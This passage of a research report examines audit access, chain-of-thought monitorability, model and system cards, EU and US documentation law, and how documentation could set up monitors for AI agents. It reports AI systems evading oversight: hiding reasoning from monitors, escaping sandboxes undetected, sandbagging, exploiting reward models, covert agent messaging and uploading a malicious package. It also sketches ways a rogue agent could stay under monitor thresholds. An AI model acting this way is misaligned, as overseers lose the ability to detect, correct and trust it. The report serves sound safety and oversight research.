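This makes the "cryptographic" triggers in Haralambiev's proof less of a concern where data poisoning is the only threat. But the defender needs examples of the trigger, and may get them only after an incident. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful for stopping a backdoor from working again than for early warning. It also does not apply to an insider at the developer who can edit the weights directly.

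### The dispute over audit access

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need white-box access to run stronger attacks, study a model's internal workings and fine-tune it to see what it can do. Catching the backdoors planted through random numbers would also require outside-the-box access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, works for any kind of model and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. The paper does not settle when auditors need more access, so its position is compatible with that of Casper and colleagues.

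*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) reports the most direct experiment. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which had only API access, did not. This is evidence that deeper access helps, but four teams is a small sample, and the result does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the three successful teams had both.

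In December 2025, AISI reported a related exercise that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging. The auditors could not reliably tell which models were underperforming on purpose. Black-box methods failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Methods that used the model's internals were more promising but still not dependable.

Developers have reasons to limit access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from one group of assessors on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Security is a serious concern because anyone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards. Having auditors work on the company's premises reduces this risk, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment in its protocols.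 Trade secrets are harder to protect because auditors will remember what they learn.

OpenAI announced these assessments on 16 November 2026, with four organisations:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with scoped access |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what its monitors missed | One training run in the first phase |
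| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. That is far more than an API customer gets, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this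 kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Security seems a better reason for keeping the weights on site than for restricting whom assessors may interview. An employee can tell an assessor about a problem the assessor would not have known to look for.

The publication terms also affect what outsiders can learn. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers should at least be able to tell whether Apollo looked and found nothing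 or was unable to look.

Access is of limited use without enough time. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack spent only six days on site, according to Mother Jones. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often incomplete, wrong or overconfident.

### Written reasoning as a narrowing window

A monitor without access to an agent's activations can still get some evidence of why the agent acts by reading its written reasoning. In experiments by METR (2026), the rate at which monitors caught GPT-5 carrying out secret side tasks was over 50 percentage points higher when they could read its reasoning. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, possibly because METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, or because the monitors already caught Claude very often from its actions alone.

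A model's written reasoning has always been an incomplete record. In the tests that Help Net Security describes, some models wrote almost nothing about the step where they cheated. When asked afterwards, models identified their behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

According to evidence from late 2026, this window is narrowing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

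Models need to write less of their reasoning down. According to AISI figures reported by the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a different set of tasks and roughly estimates 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had previously expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028. A model that can do the equivalent of 40 minutes of planning without writing could plan some harmful actions without leaving a trace in its written reasoning.

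Models have also gained more control over their written reasoning. This looked like a minor problem in March 2026. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* reports an OpenAI study in which 13 models followed instructions about the form of their reasoning between 0.1% and about 15.4% of the time. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained tool calls but no written reasoning.

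These tests measure what models can do when instructed to. 凤凰网 notes that AISI has no figures for how often models leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use, and that models still struggle to control reasoning that runs to tens of thousands of words.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that models which predict text better after initial training also reason better without writing, as do models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call their measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. Developers are unlikely to give up better text prediction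 to preserve monitoring, since they want it for its own sake.

A monitor that reads only a model's actions cannot fully make up for losing access to its reasoning. In AISI's most weakly protected simulated sandbox, 45% of the escape attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering such a monitor, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off, and the model refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every case in which escaping required the most complex actions. A company whose vendor withholds the model's reasoning has roughly the same information as this monitor.

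*astra is hard to monitor* quotes a similar assessment from OpenAI itself, which warned that further declines of this kind would soon leave it with "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misalignment. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than its predecessor at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

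Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training a model to keep its reasoning informative. The training substantially restored monitoring in models whose reasoning the researchers had deliberately degraded, and helped monitors predict the behaviour of ordinary models on three benchmarks. But only those who can train the model can use this method, and a customer who gets a summary cannot check whether it worked. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish indicators for five conditions that reasoning monitors depend on, so that outsiders could at least see which condition had failed.

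## What model documentation records and how complete it is

Such indicators could appear in the model cards and system cards that developers already publish. Laws in the European Union and California now require developers to report some of the information in these documents, though part of it goes only to regulators.

### The original model card

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a record of one or two pages to accompany every released machine-learning model. Organisations were using such models in hiring, medicine and policing with little information about where they failed. The proposed card has nine sections, shown here with entries from a sample card for a program that detects smiles in photos:

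| Section | What it records | Entry for the smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence | Version 1, from 2018, a convolutional neural network |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses that are out of scope | Finding smiling photos, but not judging emotions |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Age and gender tested; camera and lighting relevant but untested |
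| Metrics | Measures of performance, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates, all at a threshold of 0.5 |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reasons for choosing it | Part of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same details, or a summary if the data is confidential | Another part of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | "Smiling" verdicts much more often wrong for older men |
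| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps to reduce them | The photos show public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | No results by skin type |

The template suits a classifier with one narrow task and is mainly meant to show whether errors affect some groups of people more than others. None of the nine sections covers deception, actions outside the user's instructions, or monitoring after release.

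A second sample card, for a classifier of toxic comments, shows why each new version needs an updated card. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better, so anyone relying on the old results would have misjudged the new model.

Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of its writers. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and suggested outside audits as a further check.

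### System cards for frontier models

Unlike the original model card, a system card also covers the safeguards around a model. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The card is 319 pages long, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The system card for a later version, Claude Mythos 5.1, reports an automated audit in which Anthropic found slightly more misaligned behaviour overall than in Claude Opus 5, and less than in Mythos 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to help people misuse it and to accept unverifiable claims that they had permission. But it was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task.

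The card also includes evidence from real use inside Anthropic, where the company's monitoring caught rare cases of the model working around safety restrictions.

How a test is set up can change what its score means. A variant of Mythos 5.1 trained only to be helpful scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation on a test of running influence campaigns. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared to be saturated, meaning that models now score too high for it to distinguish between them.

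Companies sometimes correct these details after publication. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic changed the effort level at which Fable 5 had done best on one benchmark from "max" to "high". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a similar change log. Six days after publication, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had constructed after training, and how its "honeypot" test, which tempts a model to misbehave, relates to the training and to the attack on Hugging Face. The relation to training matters because a model can pass a test that resembles its training and still behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

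In the same card, OpenAI admits that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it", as quoted by Transformer, a news site that covers AI. OpenAI regards the model's own alignment as the main protection and the monitoring of its written reasoning as an additional layer. In its safety overview, OpenAI says the evidence of Astra evading its monitors comes largely from tests that instructed the model to do so.

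For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic presented its assessment of alignment risk as a list of changes to earlier claims. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic considered five of its eight claims unaffected. The model's greater capabilities weakened the support for the other three, but not enough to change Anthropic's conclusions. Mowshowitz likes the format but fears that a company could explain away each small change until the whole argument was no longer credible. A monitor with a moving baseline can similarly miss a large change that happens in small steps.

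System cards can also miss the worst behaviour. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Claude Opus 4.8. But in one of the cybersecurity incidents Anthropic later reviewed, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness in earlier system cards, but considers these incidents more serious. Both assessments can be correct, because a model with a low average level of misaligned behaviour can still, on rare occasions, do something severe.

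### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation and give information about the models to businesses that build on them. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers a way to meet these requirements and includes a Model Documentation Form. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to frontier models, which take far more computing power to train than most general-purpose models.

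| | EU form | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must document | Providers of general-purpose models, with an exemption for many open-source ones | Developers of frontier models, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers of frontier models |
| What | Design, size, uses, training process, data, computing power and energy | Uses and restrictions; large developers add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Safety framework and reports, similar to California's |
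| Who may read it | Regulators on request, and companies that build on the model | Anyone, apart from permitted redactions | Anyone, apart from permitted redactions |
| When to update | When relevant information changes | With each new or substantially modified model | Similar to California |
| Status in December 2026 | Duties in force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed, but not in force until 1 January 2027 |

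The EU form specifies who may receive each entry. Companies that build on a model can ask for further information, which a developer that has signed the Code should normally provide within 14 days. Developers must keep old versions of the form for ten years. They do not have to publish the form, so an ordinary user may never see it. Models that were already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

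The form contains little about behaviour. For models that pose what the AI Act calls systemic risk, another chapter of the Code requires developers to send a separate safety report to the EU's AI Office. The report must address loss of control, among other risks, and developers should update it at least every six months for their most capable models.

In California, a system card can serve as the required public report. Developers may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must explain what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

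SB 53 also gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. This would exclude many cases of rogue behaviour, such as the false police tip in Philadelphia. The public cannot read the individual reports. The RAISE Act will shorten the usual deadline to 72 hours.

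The AI Act has separate documentation rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) summarises these rules, which cover a system's purpose, design, data, tests, performance and risk management. They also require a plan for monitoring the system after release, which the original model card lacks.

### How complete the documents are

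In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. They found that developers filled in the training section most often, and the sections on environmental impact, evaluation and limitations least often. More recent studies have similarly found that documentation covers technical details more fully than risks.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on their main models in spring 2025. Seven companies submitted reports on their own practices. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers independently scored each of the 1,300 items and agreed on 89.4%. The companies could then respond, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

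The final average was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14. The average was 58 in 2024, but the two figures are hard to compare because 55 indicators were new and only nine had stayed the same. Some companies clearly became less open. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Several of the indicators concern evidence that outsiders would need to judge a model's behaviour:

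| Disclosure | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the capability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests from before release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well risk mitigations work | 3 |
| Overlap between training data and test data | 0 |
| A change log | 13 |

The missing figures on overlap between training and test data are a serious gap, because a model trained on the test questions may have memorized the answers. The change logs are more encouraging, but at least six companies had not published a protocol for naming and retiring versions, so customers might struggle to tell which version they were using.

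In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) first examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially, and only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how the model arrives at its answers.

Mamirov and colleagues then scored the public documentation of 50 models. For each item, a program searched the web and three language models voted on whether the information was detailed, superficial or absent. The models lost the most points on deception, 148 of the 200 available (74%). They lost 62% of the available points on hallucinations and 58% on child safety. These figures are only a rough guide, because Mamirov and colleagues do not report how often the language models agreed with human reviewers. They also give the number of scored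 items as 23 in their description of the method but list 36 in their table.

xAI's results differ sharply between the two studies. It tied for last place in the Index but scored about 80% in the Atlas, among the best. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the Index covered Grok 3 and the documents that Mamirov and colleagues reviewed included a card for the later Grok 4.1. The two scales also reward different things. The Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and severe risks. The Index devotes 34 of its 100 indicators to the resources behind a model, such as data and computing power, and another 36 to what happens after release. A company can therefore publish a detailed safety card and still disclose very little else.

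*Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compares model documentation with 43 requirements drawn from sources that include 26 guidelines on AI and ethics. Mitchell and colleagues' template covers 20 of the requirements. Five model cards that earlier studies had praised cover 13 between them, and five cards for popular models on Hugging Face cover 11.

Some of the gaps are directly relevant to monitoring. None of the ten cards explained how the developer logs users' interactions or would keep checking the model's accuracy. However, the sample is small and includes no system cards for frontier models.

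### What "standardised" can mean

Standardised documents might have the same fields, give results in the same units from tests run under the same settings, or use a format that software can read. A template can achieve one of these without the others.

In practice, model documents rarely even share the same fields. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they analysed. Information about usage appeared under 97 names and evaluation under 52. A person can usually recognise that two headings mean the same thing, but a program that compares hundreds of model cards needs a list of all the variants.

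Agreeing on units and test settings is harder. Suppose two developers report that their agents misbehave 1% of the time, but one counts individual tool calls and the other counts whole sessions. If a session has 20 calls, each with an independent 1% chance of misbehaviour, the first agent misbehaves in about 18% of its sessions. The results can also depend on how much reasoning the model is allowed to do, which tools it has and whether its safeguards are on.

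Mamirov and colleagues recommend JSON, a text format that labels every value, for machine-readable documents. They propose a core of 20 to 30 fields, including intended uses, known risks and the exact names of benchmarks. Software could then automatically compare a new version with the previous one. But the comparison would be misleading if the two versions' benchmark scores came from tests with different settings.

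| Template | Same fields | Same units and test settings | Machine-readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues' model card | Suggested, but authors may adapt them | No, authors choose the metrics | No |
| Frontier system cards | No common set across companies | No | Mostly PDFs and web pages |
| EU Model Documentation Form | Yes | Only for some entries, such as computing power | No required data format |
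| SB 53 report | A list of required topics | No | No required data format |
| Lucaj and colleagues' templates | Yes, separately for data, models and applications | No | Partly, with a design suited to automation |
| Mamirov and colleagues' proposal | Yes | Exact benchmark names, but no common settings | Yes |

The largest gap, in the middle column, is that no template in the table requires developers to run the same tests of misaligned behaviour. A monitor therefore could not reliably compare one company's reported rate with another's. Comparing successive models from one company is easier, provided that the company keeps its tests the same and discloses any changes.

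Old versions of documentation also need to remain available. Lucaj and colleagues recommend treating each version of a document as a permanent record, so that people can reconstruct past results. If a developer overwrites its documentation, an investigator may not be able to tell which settings or limitations it listed at the time of an incident.

### Why developers withhold detail

Documentation takes work from engineers, safety researchers and communications staff, who often belong to separate teams. One company declined to take part in the Index because its staff were too busy. To reduce the burden, Wan and colleagues asked about only the five largest sources of each kind of data. They also gave credit to companies that lacked a piece of information but named the supplier who had it, so companies earned some points in the Index without providing the information itself.

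Competition is another common reason for withholding information. Details about data and computing power could help rivals, and details about data could also help authors and publishers suing AI companies over copyright. Wan and colleagues point out that IBM satisfied all 34 indicators about the resources behind its model, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. They conclude that openness depends largely on a company's own choices. Their conclusion is only partly convincing, because IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million, and a company that has spent far more to build a leading model has more to lose from disclosure.

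The three highest scorers in the Index all sell mainly to other businesses, so one company had a weak argument when it objected that such transparency was inappropriate for that kind of business.

Security is a better reason for withholding some details. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their models from theft. They include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for withholding other information. Wan and colleagues think such general descriptions do little or no damage to security. The same is probably true of a general description of a monitor, but an attacker who knew the monitor's exact threshold could try to stay just below it.

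Companies may also fear that reporting a risk will help people sue them. Wan and colleagues suggest this is a reason developers publish more about capabilities, which help sell a model, than about risks. A legal duty to report reduces this fear somewhat, because competitors must report too and a company that discloses a risk no longer stands out.

Developers can also give different readers different amounts of detail, as the EU form does. Regulators can ask for the whole form, including how the developer trained the model and how much computing power that took. A company that builds on the model gets information such as the model's intended uses, the inputs it accepts and how to integrate it. A company that runs its own monitor will therefore know what the model is for, but may have no figures on how often it misbehaves.

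## How documentation could feed a monitor

A company can use a model's documentation to set up its monitor even without figures on misbehaviour. Five kinds of information would be useful, and Red Hat's *AI System Card* (2026) covers four of them at least in part. The card describes Ask Red Hat, an assistant that answers customers' questions about the software company's products.

| Field | What a monitor could do with it | Ask Red Hat's entry |
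|---|---|---|
| Intended use and permitted tools | Mark the boundary of normal behaviour | Answers from public Red Hat documents, in 12 languages, but no writing of code |
| Version and change history | Explain a change in behaviour | Version 1.0.1, and the month of each fix |
| Test results, with settings and sample sizes | Supply a reference rate | None |
| Known failures | Give a targeted detector something to look for | Six short entries on past fixes |
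| Incident contact | Send an alarm to the right people | A security email address |

The card's list of languages could prevent false alarms like those that Swahili conversations caused in Feng and colleagues' monitor. An operator who sees that Ask Red Hat supports Czech and Korean can add examples in those languages before any customer uses either one.

Topic limits are harder to turn into an alarm. The instructions for Ask Red Hat tell it to decline questions unrelated to Red Hat, but the company warns in the card that the assistant sometimes answers them anyway, and the company treats harmless cases as acceptable. A monitor that flagged every off-topic answer would produce alarms that nobody intends to act on.

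### Declaring what is normal

Makers of internet-connected devices have a standard way to declare normal behaviour to a monitor. *Manufacturer Usage Description Specification* (Lear, Droms and Romascanu, 2019) defines a file in which a manufacturer lists the network access its device needs. *Detecting Anomalous Microflows in IoT Volumetric Attacks* (2023) describes an anomaly detector based on such files and gives the example of a smart plug, which looks up internet addresses, checks the time, contacts its manufacturer's server and takes commands from an app on the local network. Any other connection is suspicious. An AI agent that only processes invoices might have a similarly short list, unlike one that browses the web.

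However, four years after the standard appeared, manufacturers had still not supplied files for their devices. *Verifying and Monitoring IoTs Network Behavior using MUD Profiles* (Benson, Roughan and Sivaraman, 2019) describes a workaround, a tool that generates the file from a device's recorded traffic. But a file made this way is a learned baseline rather than a declaration by the manufacturer, so if an attacker already controlled the device when its traffic was recorded, the file would list the attacker's server as normal.

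The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of experts from seven governments' cybersecurity agencies, recommends a comparable inventory for AI systems. It would include the outside services a system calls and the protocols its agents use to communicate. A monitor could then treat any other channel between agents as suspicious, such as the software repository that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. It would still have to detect that the directory names were messages.

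The inventory is voluntary, and the group stresses that it does little for security unless companies connect it to other tools. The group considered including a system's level of autonomy but decided against a separate entry. A later version may add one. ANSSI, the French agency in the group, says in its notice *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026) that the document is likely to change with the technology.

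### Histories, failures and contacts

A change history can explain an alarm, as Together AI's changelog did for one that Chauvin and colleagues reported. A match between an alarm and a logged change is stronger evidence when the provider makes changes rarely and dates them precisely. If updates come every 30 days and the log gives the day, an unrelated alarm has about a 1 in 30 chance of falling on an update day. Red Hat's card gives only months, and it lists fixes in five of the eight months from April to November 2025. An unrelated alarm in that period would have had about a 5 in 8 chance of falling in a month with a listed fix and wrongly seeming explained.

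The G7 group's inventory also includes a hash of the model, a short code computed from the model's file that changes if anyone alters even one weight. Someone who runs an open-weight model can detect a swap without any statistics by recomputing the hash and comparing it with the published one. A customer who uses a model through an API doesn't have the file, so they would still need to test the model's answers.

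Entries on known failures help most when they describe what the failure looks like. One entry in Red Hat's card reads "Upgrade Granite Guardian to 3.3 model". Granite Guardian is the model that filters Ask Red Hat's inputs and outputs. The entry records the repair but doesn't describe the failure a detector would need to look for. The company's issue numbers also skip from 0003 to 0005, and a reader cannot tell whether the missing issue is still open, belongs to another product or never existed.

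An incident contact in a model card can shorten the time between an alarm and a response, though it does not improve detection. It helps only people who know which system is responsible. If an unidentified agent broke into a website, the site's owner would not know which model card to check.

### A reference rate

Suppose a card reports that a model refused 2.0% of 10,000 test prompts, and a monitor then sees it refuse 2.6% of 10,000 prompts of the same kind. A standard test for the difference between two rates is:

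z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of prompts, and p is the rate for both samples combined, 2.3%. This gives a z of about 2.8. If nothing had changed, a gap this large would occur about once in 200 comparisons, so it is worth investigating. A rise in refusals may be the first visible sign that the provider has changed the model or its safeguards, though it is not in itself rogue behaviour.

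If the card's figure had come from only 500 prompts, z would be about 0.8, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 40% of the time. Collecting more live data would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the card's figure, and z would stay below 1 even with unlimited live prompts. If the card gives no sample size, the operator cannot tell which of these cases applies.

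The kind of prompt matters as much. Suppose the model refuses 1% of ordinary prompts and 11% of borderline ones, such as questions about dangerous drug doses. If borderline prompts make up 10% of the developer's test, the overall refusal rate is 2.0%. If they make up 16% of live traffic, the rate is 2.6%, although the model has not changed. Different settings, such as a new system prompt, could produce the same gap. Comparing the two rates is meaningful only if the sample size, prompts and settings are known.

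Few developers publish their prompts, but if one does, the operator can run them again under the same settings. The test becomes much more sensitive if the developer also publishes the original result for each prompt. Suppose the model now refuses 100 prompts that it used to answer, and answers 40 that it used to refuse. The totals are still 200 and 260 refusals, but z is now (100 − 40)/√(100 + 40), or about 5.1. However, published prompts may end up in the training data of later models and stop being a fair test.

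A monitor that checks every number in a card also needs a stricter threshold. If it checked 50 independent rates and raised an alarm whenever z exceeded 2.8 in either direction, it would raise a false alarm about once every four times it checked the full set.

### Policy Cards

A rule is more useful than a rate for actions that should never happen. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes giving each deployed agent a JSON file of such rules. The deploying organisation would write this card, so the card could cover local laws and the agent's particular job, which the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee.

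A Policy Card has ten sections. They include the agent's scope, its rules, its duties (such as recording a customer's consent), the events to log, performance limits and the procedure for changing the card. Each rule specifies an actor, an action, a resource, a condition and one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. In Mavračić's example of an agent that makes bank payments, the main rules are:

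| Effect | When it applies to a payment |
|---|---|
| Allow | The customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70, the device is sufficiently trusted, there is no sanctions match, the amount is at most £2,000 and the payee is not new |
| Require escalation | The risk score is 0.70 or more, a new payee would get £1,000 or more, the device is not trusted enough, the location does not match, or there is a partial match with a sanctions list |
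| Deny | The customer has not passed identity checks, there is a sanctions match, the account may belong to a money mule, or there are signs of tampering |

Suppose the agent tries to send £1,500 to a new payee. The check would work as follows:

1. A gateway between the agent and the bank's payment system holds the request.
2. The gateway looks up the facts that the rules mention, such as the risk score and whether the payee is new.
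3. It finds that the escalation rule applies, because a new payee would get more than £1,000.
4. It passes the request to a supervisor, and the payment goes ahead only if the supervisor approves it.
5. It logs the rule, the amount and the scores, so that an auditor can later replay the decision.

The gateway also needs a default for payments that match none of the three rules, such as a low-risk payment of £5,000 to a familiar payee. It needs an order of priority too, because a small payment with a location mismatch can match both "allow" and "require escalation". Escalating in both cases would be the cautious choice.

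Mavračić also describes agents that read their own cards and check themselves. This could help a well-behaved agent avoid mistakes, but a rogue agent might ignore its card. The gateway should therefore be outside the agent's control and get its facts from the bank's own systems.

Rules and anomaly detection would complement each other. The example card sets off a detector when an agent makes more than three payments in an hour. An agent that sent £1,999 to a familiar payee three times an hour could stay within every rule and still move about £144,000 in a day. An anomaly detector with a baseline of two payments a day would raise an alarm within hours. Conversely, an agent that slowly increased its payments might also raise a moving baseline, but the £2,000 limit would stay the same until someone approved a new card.

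Mavračić's test was much narrower. A validator checked the form of example cards for banking, medical triage and military drone missions, for example that every required section was present and that a card didn't expire before it took effect. It cannot check whether the rules are sensible or whether an agent would obey them. The paper has no figures for violations blocked, violations missed or legitimate actions delayed. The project's website, *Policy Cards*, offers a 90-minute workshop and pilot integrations but lists no organisation that has adopted the cards.

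### Continuously updated system cards

A Policy Card covers what an agent may do, but a monitor could also use a record of how the system has failed before. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and their Red Hat colleagues (2025) propose a system card that contains this record and changes with every release. They borrow the idea from ordinary software, where developers publish changelogs and component inventories, and known security flaws get public catalogue numbers called CVE identifiers.

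The proposed Hazard-Aware System Card would give each safety problem a similar number, such as ASH-2025-0142. The card would also list the system's components, its known hazards and their probabilities, the safeguards against them, and the fixes in each version. Software would assemble most of the card from the company's records whenever the company builds a new version, so engineers don't have to update it by hand.

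Other programs could then act on the card, for example by blocking a release if the card has no security contact, a hazard has no mitigation status, or a safeguard has reverted to an older version. Staff could also link each known hazard to instructions for containing it, such as switching to a stricter prompt, so that an alarm matching the hazard would include those instructions.

Sidhpurwala and colleagues illustrate the process with an invented health chatbot. Users find that it gives dangerous medical advice when they frame their questions around celebrity wellness trends. Live monitoring picks up a spike in complaints, staff give the hazard a number and fix it, and the company publishes a new card on 23 July 2025. In this example monitoring improves the card, but the new card could also help later monitoring. A targeted detector could look for medical questions that mention celebrities,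 and a customer who noticed the chatbot declining such questions could find the reason in the changelog.

Publishing hazards may also show attackers where to look. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would therefore publish general descriptions and share exact prompts and filter thresholds only with trusted parties. Those are the details a targeted detector needs most, so a customer running its own monitor would have to be a trusted party. Until a central body exists, each company would also issue its own hazard numbers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect this to cause overlaps and confusion but prefer it to having no numbers.

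They released a program that generates such cards, but they did not measure whether the cards help anyone. The clearest adoption so far is at their own company, Red Hat, which listed system cards for seven of its products in June 2026. The card for Ask Red Hat follows the proposal only in part. It uses the company's own issue numbers and gives no probabilities for hazards. When Red Hat announced the first card, it said it expected operations software to eventually generate and read such cards in real time.

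The research system Patra is closer to that goal. *AI/ML Model Cards in Edge AI Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) describes how it continuously records the behaviour of models running at the edge, on devices near where the data originates. Other software can search Patra's model cards when choosing a model. A monitor could use the same link between cards and live records, but noticing that a model has gone rogue is harder than choosing a suitable one.

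### How a card can mislead a monitor

To set a threshold, an operator needs to know how much sessions vary, which even an accurate average does not show. Suppose a card reports an average of 7.5 tool calls per session. If the standard deviation is 1.5, a session with 14 calls is 4.3 standard deviations above the average and very unusual. If the standard deviation is 6, the same session is only 1.1 above and unremarkable. A developer could publish the standard deviation too, but it would describe the developer's tests, and live use is likely to be more varied.

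Differences between customers also weaken the comparison of refusal rates. Suppose the 10,000 live prompts came from 100 customers who sent 100 each, and refusals for the same customer have a correlation of 0.05. The live sample then provides only as much information as about 1,700 independent prompts, and z falls from 2.8 to about 1.5.

Mitchell and colleagues and *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) also point out that a card is only as accurate as its developer makes it. Still, a false card can be useful if it contains a claim that someone can check. Suppose a card gives an agent's rate of unauthorised actions as 0.1% of sessions, and a customer who examines 1,000 sessions finds eight with such an action. If the rate were correct for that customer's use, the chance of finding eight or more would be about 1 in 100,000. Either the card is wrong or the agent behaves differently in this setting,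 and the customer has good reason to find out which.

A published rate that is too high is more dangerous for a monitor than one that is too low. If the card listed 1% instead of 0.1%, eight cases in 1,000 sessions would look normal. Developers have little reason to exaggerate their models' faults, but a cautious developer might publish an upper limit instead of a best estimate. A card meant for a monitor should therefore label the rate as one or the other.

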